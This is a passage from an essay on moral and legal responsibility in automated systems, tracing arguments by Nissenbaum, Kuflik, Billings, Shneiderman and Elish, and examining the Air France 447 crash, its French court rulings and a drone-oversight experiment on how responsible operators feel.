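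She asked the profession to agree on a standard of care, including simpler designs, independent audits and proper testing. Such a standard would help separate careless mistakes from those a competent programmer might still make. She also wanted strict liability for defective consumer software and for software with a large effect on people's lives. Under strict liability, a producer must compensate victims even if nobody can show that the producer was careless.

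Nissenbaum warned against confusing compensation with accountability. If five companies share the cost of an injury, each pays less, but five people who were all at fault can each be fully accountable for it. Her third proposal, strict liability, therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives a company a reason to take more care, but the company could pay every victim without finding out who made the mistake.

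Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum among them, later returned to the four barriers in a paper on machine learning.

### Rational transfer or abdication?

Nissenbaum was mainly concerned with what happens after an accident. Moor (1979) had earlier asked whether people should hand decisions over to computers in the first place. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, he argued that the answer should depend in large part on evidence about computers' competence. He thought that people must always choose the basic goals and values, but he saw no general reason to require that they be able to override every decision.

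In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik thought much of the confusion about this question came from the word "responsible", which he used in six senses.

| Sense | What it means to be responsible |
|---|---|
| Causal | To bring something about, as a strong wind brings down a tree |
| Functional | To do a job within a system, as the heart pumps blood |
| Moral accountability | To be someone who can properly be asked for reasons, apologies or amends |
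| Honorific | To act with proper care for others |
| Role | To have a task that one has justifiably taken on or received |
| Oversight | To review how someone or something else performs, and step in or take the job away if necessary |

A computer can clearly be responsible in the causal and functional senses. Kuflik thought people could also assign it a decision-making role, but could never completely give up oversight. He did not need to settle whether computers are conscious. He thought their decisions carried out more basic decisions made by designers and programmers, who remained morally accountable for them.

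Kuflik's main example was an airliner whose computer is more reliable overall than its pilots. He agreed that a pilot should not override it merely out of boredom or to save a little fuel. But a computer that is more reliable on average is not necessarily more reliable in every situation. If it were flying the aircraft straight into a mountain, a pilot might easily recognize the mistake. Kuflik therefore favored letting qualified people override a computer in certain well-defined emergencies.

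He considered the objection that the pilot might be hallucinating. The design could require two crew members to agree before either took over, and they could ask others on board what they saw. This works best when the crew has plenty of time and can see the mountain clearly, but the Strasbourg crew had little time and could not see the mountain in cloud at night.

An override can also do harm. Suppose that a computer makes a disastrous mistake once in every million flights and that crews with an override prevent 80 percent of the resulting crashes. The override then prevents 0.8 crashes per million flights. Suppose also that crews wrongly override a healthy computer ten times per million flights, and that one in ten of these mistakes causes a crash:

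10 × 0.1 = 1 crash per million flights

With these invented figures, the override causes more deaths than it prevents, if the crashes are equally deadly. If the computer's mistakes were twice as common, the override would prevent 1.6 crashes and be worth having. The argument for an override therefore gets weaker as computers improve, unless crews also get better at knowing when to use it.

Kuflik allowed that it might sometimes be right to give up the power to override a computer during an operation. But he insisted on keeping what he called background oversight, which means periodically reviewing the computer's performance and being ready to take away its role. For example, an airline could prevent pilots from overriding a system in flight and still withdraw the system if its record was poor.

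Kuflik compared this with going to a doctor. Patients can sensibly accept a diagnosis they could not have made themselves, but they should leave if the doctor is drunk or prescribes something bizarre. People can keep their autonomy without thinking through every decision themselves if they stay alert to obvious signs of trouble and occasionally make a more thorough review.

Kuflik's account of when to trust an expert is persuasive, but reviewing a computer's judgments may be harder than noticing that a doctor is drunk. If APACHE predicted too often that patients would die, and doctors withdrew treatment whenever it did, those patients would die and the predictions would appear correct. Useful oversight would require an independent way to judge who might have lived with treatment. Kuflik also warned that people who relied too heavily on computers could lose touch with the human experience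 behind the programs. Like Billings, he wanted operators to have meaningful work that would keep them alert.

Moor pointed out to Kuflik that a program can change beyond what its programmers wrote. Kuflik answered that whoever made it capable of changing still bore the ultimate responsibility. Andreas Matthias was less confident in 2004. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he argued that a "responsibility gap" was growing, because the less people can control what a computer does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Kuflik's answer is more convincing when programmers choose to release a system they know they cannot predict than when they have good reason to think they understand it.

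Kuflik considered more than reliability in deciding which jobs computers should do. He thought people might reasonably give a tedious job to a computer that did it slightly worse, provided that mistakes would not endanger anyone. They might also keep a job that a computer could do better, such as choosing birthday presents, because leaving the choice to a program would defeat much of the point of giving them, even if it chose perfectly.

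### User autonomy and value-sensitive design

In their workshop proposal *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) then turned to the control users needed for their own purposes. They defined autonomy as the ability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They described a colleague, "Jim", whose new video-conferencing equipment worked well during his first call. But neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so when the call ended he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He attached an index card to the camera to cover the lens and sewed a felt bag for the microphone.

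A system can also undermine autonomy if the control users need is too complicated to use, or if they do not know what the system is doing. *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) applied the idea to programs that act on a user's behalf. It proposed judging these programs by how well they supported autonomy, as well as by familiar measures such as reliability and efficiency, but accepted that some limits on autonomy could be justified.

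More control for the user is not always better. One workshop participant had built software to teach US Navy students how to start a steam propulsion plant. Students who tried different sequences understood the plant well, but the Navy wanted them to learn a single procedure. It had good reasons, since sailors rotate through jobs and a fixed procedure may be easier to follow under stress. But a sailor who knew only the procedure might be less able to cope when something broke.

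Autonomy and responsibility also do not always go together. Jim wanted control of the camera to protect his own privacy. A doctor needs control over a drug system mainly for the patient's sake, and a doctor who has that control may still use it badly.

Friedman and Nissenbaum presented the workshop as a continuation of their work on responsible computer use. Both lines of work contributed to value-sensitive design, which systematically accounts for human values throughout a technology's design. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) listed 12 values that designers often need to consider. For accountability they cited the 1992 argument about moral agency and the 1995 interviews, and for autonomy the 1997 paper on software agents.

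Computer ethicists of the 1990s asked designers to consider everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. Medical records software, for example, had often served insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses while neglecting patients' privacy. They also asked designers to deal with conflicts between values. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments makes employees more accountable to one another but gives them less privacy.

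Friedman and colleagues defined accountability as the properties that allow others to trace an action to a particular person, group or institution. This is narrower than Nissenbaum's idea of someone stepping forward to answer for a harm. If a hospital's computer recorded which doctor accepted each of APACHE's recommendations, the decisions would be traceable even if the doctors had accepted them all without thinking.

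## How far do the two arguments agree?

Billings worried that pilots, like those doctors, could be formally in charge of decisions they no longer examined. He and the computer ethicists agreed on several other points, though often for different reasons, and the ethicists sometimes disagreed with one another.

| Point | Billings | Computer ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is a tool | It is the pilot's tool, even if it can learn | Friedman and Kahn held that computers have no intentions, and that designs should not suggest otherwise |
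| A person has final authority | The pilot must be able to intervene | Friedman and Kahn wanted doctors to decide, but Moor saw no general need for an override |
| The person needs information | Pilots need it to stay involved and notice faults | Friedman and Nissenbaum thought users need it to pursue their own goals |
| The machine owes an explanation | Pilots must be able to get its reasons | Nissenbaum wanted explanations from people |
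| Responsibility stays with people | It stays with the operator | It may also fall on designers and organizations |

The two arguments agree most closely that responsibility should not pass to the machine. Most of the students Friedman and Millett interviewed took the same view. When they declined to blame the computer, 97 percent of the reasons they gave were that it lacked something it would need to be blameworthy, such as free will.

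Billings's vocabulary fits this view less well than his conclusions do. He called automation "accountable", wrote of "intelligent agents", and wanted the pilot and the machine to know each other's intent. Friedman and Kahn would probably have objected, because they feared that users would take such language literally. But Billings needed "intent" only in a modest sense. An autopilot's intent might be the altitude it is about to level off at, and a pilot can know that without believing that the autopilot wants anything.

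The two concerns may be connected in practice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites work by Sarter and Woods, who found that people may come to see automation as an independent agent with a will of its own when it acts without instructions and gives little feedback. One sign was that pilots asked what the automation was doing and why, but this is weak evidence, since drivers talk about a stubborn car in much the same way. If people do see automation as an agent, the opacity that Billings complained about would encourage the misplaced blame that Friedman and Kahn feared, and a clearer display could reduce both.

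Billings set a higher standard for the machine's explanations than most of the ethicists did, though he was willing to leave some of the explanation to training. The closest parallel is in Friedman and Nissenbaum's workshop on user autonomy, which considered programs that filter a person's mail or news. Some programs justified a recommendation by citing a similar past case. The organizers welcomed this but noted that users still could not see the program's rules, so they could not easily tell whether it was applying their own principles.

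The two arguments differ more over final authority. In a 1997 talk, Billings said that people must have full authority over their machines, including the means to intervene "constructively". The 737 MAX's cutout switches, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim, would not have met his standard. Moor and Kuflik did not always require that people be able to intervene.

### One conditional, two remedies

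Both arguments rely on the idea that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she had authority over it and knew enough about what was happening:

responsible → authority and knowledge

Anyone who accepts this must also accept its contrapositive, which reverses the order and negates both sides:

no authority, or no knowledge → not responsible

The two statements are logically equivalent because they exclude exactly the same case, a person who is responsible but lacks authority or knowledge. Neither implies that everyone who has authority and knowledge is responsible.

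The two arguments also don't show what to do when the case they rule out seems to occur. Suppose a swimming pool admits children only with an adult, and an attendant finds a child there alone. The attendant could satisfy the rule by fetching an adult or by sending the child out. Similarly, if the law holds a pilot responsible for something the pilot cannot control, engineers could give the pilot control or lawmakers could stop holding the pilot responsible.

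Billings took the pilot's responsibility as fixed and concluded that designers must supply the authority. But his argument uses "responsible" in two senses. The pilot is legally responsible whatever the designers do, while the conditional that responsibility requires authority and knowledge is about when it is fair to hold someone responsible. If the conditional were about legal responsibility, every pilot in command would automatically have authority and knowledge, and Billings would have had no grounds for complaint. His argument therefore needs another premise, that the law should hold people responsible only when this is fair. Changing either the law or the cockpit would satisfy that premise.

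Dekker remembered Billings putting the point the other way round when they discussed Free Flight, a plan to let aircraft leave the fixed airways and take more direct routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers could not spot every conflict between aircraft on such varied paths and would have to rely on automation. Billings asked how that could be right when people would still blame the controller. In Dekker's account, Billings said that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority".

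Dekker published this in 2014, roughly twenty years after the conversations, so the exact words may not be Billings's. The substance is credible because it matches what Billings wrote in 1991 when he objected to the MITRE plan for air traffic control.

Billings does not seem to have wanted to relieve controllers of responsibility, although the remark, taken alone, would support doing so. Dekker also recalled him saying that people who remain responsible must keep the authority to act on that responsibility. The version of the principles Dekker gives for controllers begins with their responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Billings was arguing that the plan should change because it was unfair.

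The choice of remedy makes a practical difference. Suppose the software misses a conflict that no controller could have seen. Planners might restore the controller's authority by limiting aircraft to routes that a person can follow, which would give up some of the fuel savings. Or they could keep the direct routes and remove the controller's responsibility by making the organization that runs the software answer for conflicts the software misses. That would be fairer to the controller. It would not in itself make passengers safer, but it would give the organization a stronger reason to improve the software.

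Planners could also divide the responsibility. The controller would be responsible for handling the conflicts the software displays, and the organization would be responsible for those it fails to display. This division is easier to reconcile with Nissenbaum's view of accountability than with Billings's demand for full authority.

"Full" authority is too strict a condition. A pilot has no authority over the wind but can still be responsible for landing badly in it. People can also lack control or knowledge through their own fault, for instance because they never read the manual. The conditional is most plausible when it covers only the part of the outcome that a person could have affected, and counts what they could reasonably have known.

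The same question now comes up outside aviation. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except for a person who acts as a rubber stamp, and discusses self-driving cars as one case. A more prominent override button would restore little authority to that person if they still lacked the time or information to use it well.

### Safety, moral agency and who else is responsible

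Billings wrote in 1991 that the most important thing automation could do was make aviation better at preventing and tolerating errors. He wanted to keep pilots in command mainly because he thought it would make flights safer. Friedman and Kahn instead based their argument on what kinds of things can be morally responsible.

The two arguments would have different implications for an airliner that flew more safely without a pilot. Billings's safety argument would count against having a pilot, and his fairness argument would not apply, because there would be no pilot to treat unfairly. Friedman and Kahn's argument would still hold, because the computer still could not be morally responsible. But their argument gives no reason for the responsible person to be on board. An engineer or an airline manager could answer for the flight from the ground.

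Dekker recalled that Billings had come across systems that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious to them. Billings thought this was unethical as well as unsafe, and took it as a sign that the systems' developers and managers did not trust the controllers.

The larger disagreement is over who besides the operator might be responsible. In his 1997 talk, Billings started from the premise that human operators are entirely responsible for what people and machines do together. Nissenbaum thought that several people could each be fully accountable for the same harm. Friedman and Millett asked their students about the system's designer, its operator and the organization's administrators separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how long developers remain accountable for a product's harmful effects.

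The 737 MAX shows why this matters. By Billings's own reasoning, the Lion Air crew could not fairly answer for the effects of software that Boeing had left out of the manual. If only operators can be responsible, then nobody was responsible for those effects. Nissenbaum's approach traces responsibility to the people who decided what the manual should contain. Billings did impose heavy duties on designers, as with the MD-11, but he wrote much more about what they had to provide for the pilot than about how they should answer for failing to provide it.

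He could concentrate on the operator partly because pilots are unusual operators. They train for years, hold a license, have final legal authority over the flight, and share the danger because they are on board. An orderly who runs a radiation machine has little of this, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring program does not operate the program.

Real authority does not guarantee that people will feel responsible, either. Cummings was concerned about military commanders who can retarget a missile in flight from a screen more than 1,000 miles away. They have the authority to make the decision, but the distance and an interface like a video game may act as a "moral buffer" between them and the people they kill. One missile planning tool had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Cummings did not test whether the dog changed anyone's decisions, but Billings's principles do not address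 the possibility that a commander could be in command, involved and well informed, and still feel detached from the result.

Billings reasoned that responsible people need to be involved, and making people answerable may also help them stay involved. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights were less likely to follow the automation's mistakes or miss events it failed to report, and did better overall. The experiment suggests that knowing they will have to explain themselves gives people a reason to check the machine.

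### Did either side influence the other?

The written record shows little contact between the two arguments, though their similarities might suggest borrowing. Friedman and Kahn said they drew on human-factors research, which was Billings's field. Friedman and Millett included "automated pilots" in a list of computers that take part in decisions affecting people's lives, but the two papers they cited were about people's social responses to computers. Friedman and Nissenbaum's proposal for their 1996 workshop cited four works, all written by one or both of them, including one co-written with Millett.

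Most of the reviewers Billings thanked in 1991 came from NASA, the aircraft industry, the pilots' union and government agencies, but one was Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer behind the ten-level scale of automation. In 1983, nine years before Friedman and Kahn's paper, Sheridan and two colleagues had warned that people using an automated system might feel that the machine was in complete control and disclaim personal accountability for its errors. Automation researchers had therefore already raised one of the ethicists' main concerns. They seem to have rarely written about it, though, since Cummings cited a later paper by Sheridan as one of the few technical works to connect automation with moral responsibility.

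Billings and these ethicists do not appear to have cited each other in the 1990s. There may be a citation in a footnote, but there is no good evidence that either side got its argument from the other.

They came closest to meeting in February 1997, when the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on human-centered systems in Arlington, Virginia. Billings gave a plenary talk there, according to a reference list in the 2011 blog post *automation and intelligent systems*. In a copy that circulates online, he introduced himself as a user of computer systems with a background in medicine and told the audience that some of their papers terrified him. He then restated his aviation principles with "humans" in place of "pilots" and said he was convinced they applied in many other fields. He warned that a programmer might need only a line or two of code to take authority away from a person.

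Billings also joined a discussion group with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. *Serving Human Needs Through Human Centered Systems*, by Lesk, Wiederhold and colleagues, reported the group's conclusions. The group wanted people to use machines "as tools, not as substitutes", and to feel that they had solved a problem themselves instead of handing it to a black box. The report named pilots, along with librarians and mayors, among the people whose abilities computers should amplify. These conclusions sound much like Billings, but the report's reference list includes Shneiderman and not Billings.

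Some of the workshop's work reached people interested in computer ethics. Kling, Star and colleagues (1997) wrote a chapter of its report, *Human Centered Systems in the Perspective of Organizational and Social Informatics*, and Kling and Star (1998) published an article with the same title in the Association for Computing Machinery's *Computers and Society*. Two of the chapter's other authors, Phil Agre and Sara Kiesler, also contributed to Friedman's anthology *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, as did Shneiderman. The anthology reprinted the main papers on responsibility by Friedman, Kahn and Nissenbaum. The two circles overlapped, but this does not show that Friedman or Nissenbaum read Billings's work or heard him speak.

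In a 2006 article, Cummings, who taught aeronautics at MIT, cited Billings to support keeping operators engaged in decisions, and Friedman and colleagues to explain how computers could weaken a person's sense of responsibility. Cummings thanked Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist, for help with the ideas.

### Shneiderman's case for user control

Shneiderman (1990) had approached the subject from the design of ordinary software. In *Human Values and the Future of Technology*, a keynote address to an ACM conference on computers and society, he argued that confusing systems let both users and designers "blame the machine", and that better designs would help both groups accept the responsibility and credit they deserved. He thought air traffic controllers wanted machines that helped them work faster, make fewer errors and handle emergencies, not machines that did the job for them, but he gave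 no survey of controllers to support this.

He was less worried than Billings about people losing their skills, and observed that few people regret losing the skill of carrying water. But people with running water rarely have to carry it again, while pilots need their old skills immediately if the autopilot fails.

In early 1997, around the time of the workshop, Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that knew a user's interests and could take the initiative. Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control what their software did. In *Human-Centered AI*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he described the debates and wrote that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do "because they, not the machines, are responsible". Billings had given almost the same reason for making automation predictable.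 Shneiderman applied this reasoning to things as simple as dragging a file to a picture of a trash can, where the user can see both the object and the action.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treated human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions. On Sheridan's scale, the person generally loses control as the computer does more. Shneiderman thought a good design could provide a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, automates a great deal but still lets photographers take the pictures they want. He also accepted that some situations require full computer control, and that too much human control can be dangerous. His view is closer to Airbus's position on flight limits than Billings's was.

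The camera is an easy case because a photographer who dislikes the result can usually take another picture. At Nagoya, the aircraft was highly automated and the pilot had his hands on the controls, but the designers still had to decide whether the pilot or the automation would prevail when the two opposed each other.

Billings's doubts about the flexibility of computers look much weaker now, and so do the essay's claims that machine learning lacked common sense and failed in novel situations. But Shneiderman's argument about responsibility does not depend on those claims, because people who will have to answer for what a system does need to be able to anticipate its behavior, however capable it is.

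Shneiderman took some of his practical proposals directly from aviation. He wanted every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder, and he recommended incident-reporting schemes like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Billings had helped to create. Such records can help establish who was responsible if they contain the relevant data. The flight recorder in the Bangalore crash, for example, did not store the altitude the crew had selected.

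## Who is blamed when command was only nominal?

The front of a car crumples in a collision and absorbs force that would otherwise injure the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist then at the Data & Society Research Institute, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with a highly automated system can serve a similar purpose. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish called this person a moral crumple zone, in deliberate contrast to a car's crumple zone, which protects people.

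Billings thought it unfair to make pilots or controllers answer for things they could not control. Elish described how this happens anyway, whether or not anyone planned it.

### From Three Mile Island to the autopilot

Elish's first case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much water was left. The operators inferred the amount from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much, and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

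Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission called for more attention to how operators interact with their controls, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

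Elish saw a similar pattern in aviation. A 1986 newspaper article promised that the A320's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". But the US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft stayed the same for decades, and Elish wrote that courts had consistently upheld it. Responsibility stayed with the pilot even as control spread to many people and machines. This account is slightly oversimplified because the National Transportation Safety Board recognizes some exceptions, though none of them covers relying on an autopilot.

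Certification adds to the problem. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it can no longer handle the situation. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If the autopilot hands over on time and the pilot then loses control, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that has failed. This argument is more persuasive than the headlines because it does not depend on what journalists chose to emphasize.

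Elish did not claim that operators always take undeserved blame, and two accidents cannot show how often they do. The operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press took up the story. The operators also could not have known about the overdoses, because the display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Elish thought moral crumple zones were most likely to form soon after a highly publicized accident. She was writing about how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, and did not address legal liability.

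The 737 MAX would have supported her argument well because MCAS was missing from its manual. The crash she chose as her second case is harder to judge.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed 23 months later. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight from their data.

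Command in the cockpit was partly nominal even before any computer was involved. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left for a rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, shortly before the aircraft entered a stormy area. He left two copilots in charge and, without formally saying so, made the one at the controls his relief, although this pilot had only 807 hours on the type and the other had 4,479. The BEA thought the relief had all of a captain's responsibilities but not the information to make the right decisions. Once things went wrong, the more experienced copilot took the lead without anyone saying that command had changed hands.

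An A330 measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals apparently blocked them. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected.

The flight computers also changed control laws, the rules they use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under "normal law" they enforce Airbus's hard limits. Because they had rejected the conflicting speed data, they switched to a form of "alternate law" that still limited the load on the wings but no longer prevented a stall.

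The copilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to go down, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot takes the controls and raises the nose | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 | His colleague says they have lost the speeds | Silent |
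| 46 | The nose is still high, and the copilot selects full thrust | Begins to sound continuously |
| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling through about 35,000 feet | Stops within seconds |
| About 130 | The copilot lowers the nose | Starts again |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea | On and off until the end |

The aircraft had reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall, and nobody on board survived. Its last recorded descent rate was 10,912 feet per minute and its ground speed was 107 knots, or about 10,840 feet per minute, so it was descending at roughly 45 degrees. Its nose was still pointing 16 degrees above the horizon.

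The stall warning stopped because it depended on angle-of-attack sensors, whose readings the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The warning was therefore silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

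This perverse feedback came too late to explain the first failure to react, because the stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The BEA could only suggest why. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had filled the cockpit with noise for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director bars had disappeared and then reappeared with commands to raise the nose. The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since he said he had the impression that they "have speed" and reduced the thrust.

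### Did the pilots deserve the blame?

A defender of the companies could object that pilots accept command knowingly. They are trained and paid for it, and they know that an autopilot may hand them the aircraft at a bad moment. If they then fly badly, calling them a crumple zone blames someone else for their professional failure. Airbus and Air France both blamed pilot error for the crash.

Much about the flight supports this objection. Throughout the flight, the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded, so software was not counteracting the crew's inputs as it did on the 737 MAX. A procedure existed for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. On earlier flights where ice had blocked the probes, crews had generally stayed close to their intended path. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds.

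But a pilot can accept command without having the knowledge to exercise it. Neither copilot had practiced flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls took place at low altitude, and pilots in such exercises expect the stall warning. That night, the computers detected that the airspeeds conflicted but displayed no message saying so in the cockpit, so the crew had to work it out from a rapidly changing list of consequences.

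Other crews had made some of the same mistakes, repeatedly failing to apply the unreliable airspeed procedure and tending to dismiss stall warnings as false. The BEA concluded that another crew might well have ignored the first two brief warnings too. It did not conclude the same about the 54 seconds of continuous warning, but it found that the existing warning design and training together could not reliably produce the right response.

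If responsibility requires both authority and knowledge, the dispute is about what the copilots could reasonably have known, since they had the authority. The pilot flying had some chance to correct the climb, because his colleague was telling him to descend, but it is much less clear that he could have recognized the stall. Elish herself wrote that the crew had enough information to react but that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. That claim is weaker than saying they had little control, but more accurate. The pilots were probably at fault for some of what they did, but that does not mean they deserved all the blame.

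### The investigation and the criminal case

The BEA investigates only to improve safety, not to assign blame. But a journalist could easily make the accident look like the pilots' fault by quoting only the first list in its summary. That list describes the accident as a sequence of six events, starting with the conflicting airspeeds, followed by five things the crew did wrong or failed to do. A second list explains those events with factors such as missing training, poor use of reports from earlier incidents, and the lack of a clear display.

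Elish found that American coverage mostly took this form. One CNN story emphasized the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the problem with the probes. Airbus and the airline had decided to replace that model, and the first aircraft received its new probes on May 30, 2009, one day before flight 447 took off. European regulators had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to require the change.

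In the criminal case, Airbus and Air France were charged with involuntary manslaughter, and a conviction required proof that their negligence had caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it in 2021 and the trial began in 2022.

On April 17, 2023, the trial court acquitted both companies. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, though Lec'hvien's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) counted two by the airline. Airbus had not ordered replacement of the troublesome probes and had failed to combine reports from several airlines that would have shown a wider pattern. The cockpit display also gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft was transmitting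 to engineers on the ground.

The court acquitted the companies because it had not been proved that the crash would have been avoided if they had taken more care. It accepted that they had been careless, but the judge said that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal offense. The companies remained liable in civil law for the damage.

Such proof is especially hard when several faults overlap. Suppose that a company made four mistakes, each with a 60 percent chance of having made the difference, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them mattered is:

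1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

With these invented figures, nobody could prove that any particular mistake mattered, but at least one almost certainly did. In a situation like this, the calculation would overstate the prosecution's case, because the mistakes are not independent. A crew too overwhelmed to take in a better message might also have been too overwhelmed to follow a better procedure.

Prosecutors had recommended an acquittal, but they appealed ten days after the verdict. The Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) heard the case between September 29 and November 27, 2025. On May 21, 2026, it convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

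The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of the faults it had found. There were four by Airbus:

- It had not provided a message explaining the origin of the failure as soon as the problem began.
- It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from this kind of stall before the accident.
- It had rated the loss of airspeed as "major" instead of "hazardous", which would have allowed regulators to order corrective action or ground the aircraft.
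- It had been slow to pass on what it knew to the airlines.

Air France had given its crews unsuitable training and had made too little use of their reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The court of appeal held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an indirect but certain way. The link was indirect because the faults helped create the situation in which the crew lost control. The court departed from the trial court in finding that link proven with certainty. It also rejected the companies' argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying that the trial court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots' actions took place.

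It is unclear whether a better procedure would have helped. The court relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was probably already too late when the captain came back, at about that height. Recovery would have been easier earlier, but the crew would have had to recognize the stall before they could use the procedure. The case that the missing message mattered is stronger because the message would have appeared before the stall began.

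According to AFP, the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. This probably means that the pilots' errors did not relieve the companies of criminal responsibility. Taken literally, it would imply that the pilots made no mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that the companies contributed indirectly. The French airline pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the conviction in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

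The conviction may not be final. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which would review the legal questions. Air France said it would also appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

The Air France and Airbus case shows that a court can hold companies responsible for a crash, even after years of headlines about pilot error. But it took the families 17 years to get that ruling, and Reuters, in *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* (2026), put the fine at a few minutes of either company's revenue.

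### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The investigators and courts could not ask the crew how responsible they had felt. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible 274 people felt after overseeing a simulated delivery drone. These participants judged themselves, unlike the students in Friedman and Millett's 1995 interviews, who judged other people in stories.

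Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then listed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions selectable or grayed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it left the correct action available. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for it.

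Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt they knew less about the crash and had done less to cause it. Those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

The people with one option also chose more accurately and faster in the first nine videos, but this is little evidence of good judgment, because the only action they could select was the right one. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy, even though it should have made a lucky guess much more likely. The researchers concluded that the restriction improved performance only when it left people nothing to decide. They asked whether the law should require human oversight when the human adds so little.

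The participants, recruited online, were not trained operators, and nothing real depended on their choices. A pilot who has spent years learning to be responsible for the flight might still feel responsible with only one option left. But a person who approves a single recommendation thousands of times may feel less responsible than someone who does it ten times.

A feeling of responsibility is also poor evidence of actual responsibility. Nobody in the experiment could have prevented the final crash, but people with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one, because they seemed to have more choice. This was understandable, since other choices had worked in earlier videos and they had no way of knowing that none would work this time. Their moral responsibility, however, depended on what they could control and reasonably know, which for that crash was very little.

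Legal responsibility can differ from both, because it depends on whom the law names and what a court considers proved. The two Paris courts reached opposite verdicts on Airbus and Air France in 2023 and 2026 for largely the same conduct, although the moral blame the companies deserved for it had not changed.

Faas and colleagues warned that designers might exploit this gap by offering "pseudo-choices", options that give the person no real way to affect the outcome. They thought the button for rejecting every action was probably one, since it could not get the drone out of trouble. Participants pressed it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. A company could likewise add a useless second option to a system that really offers only one. The researchers considered this kind of oversight ineffective and thought it should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

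They took their results to mean that people feel responsible only when they have a meaningful choice. More worryingly, the last video suggests that the choice may only have to look meaningful. An operator with a useless second button might then accept blame that belongs to the company. Elish pointed out that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights.

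## Does keeping a human in command make flying safer?

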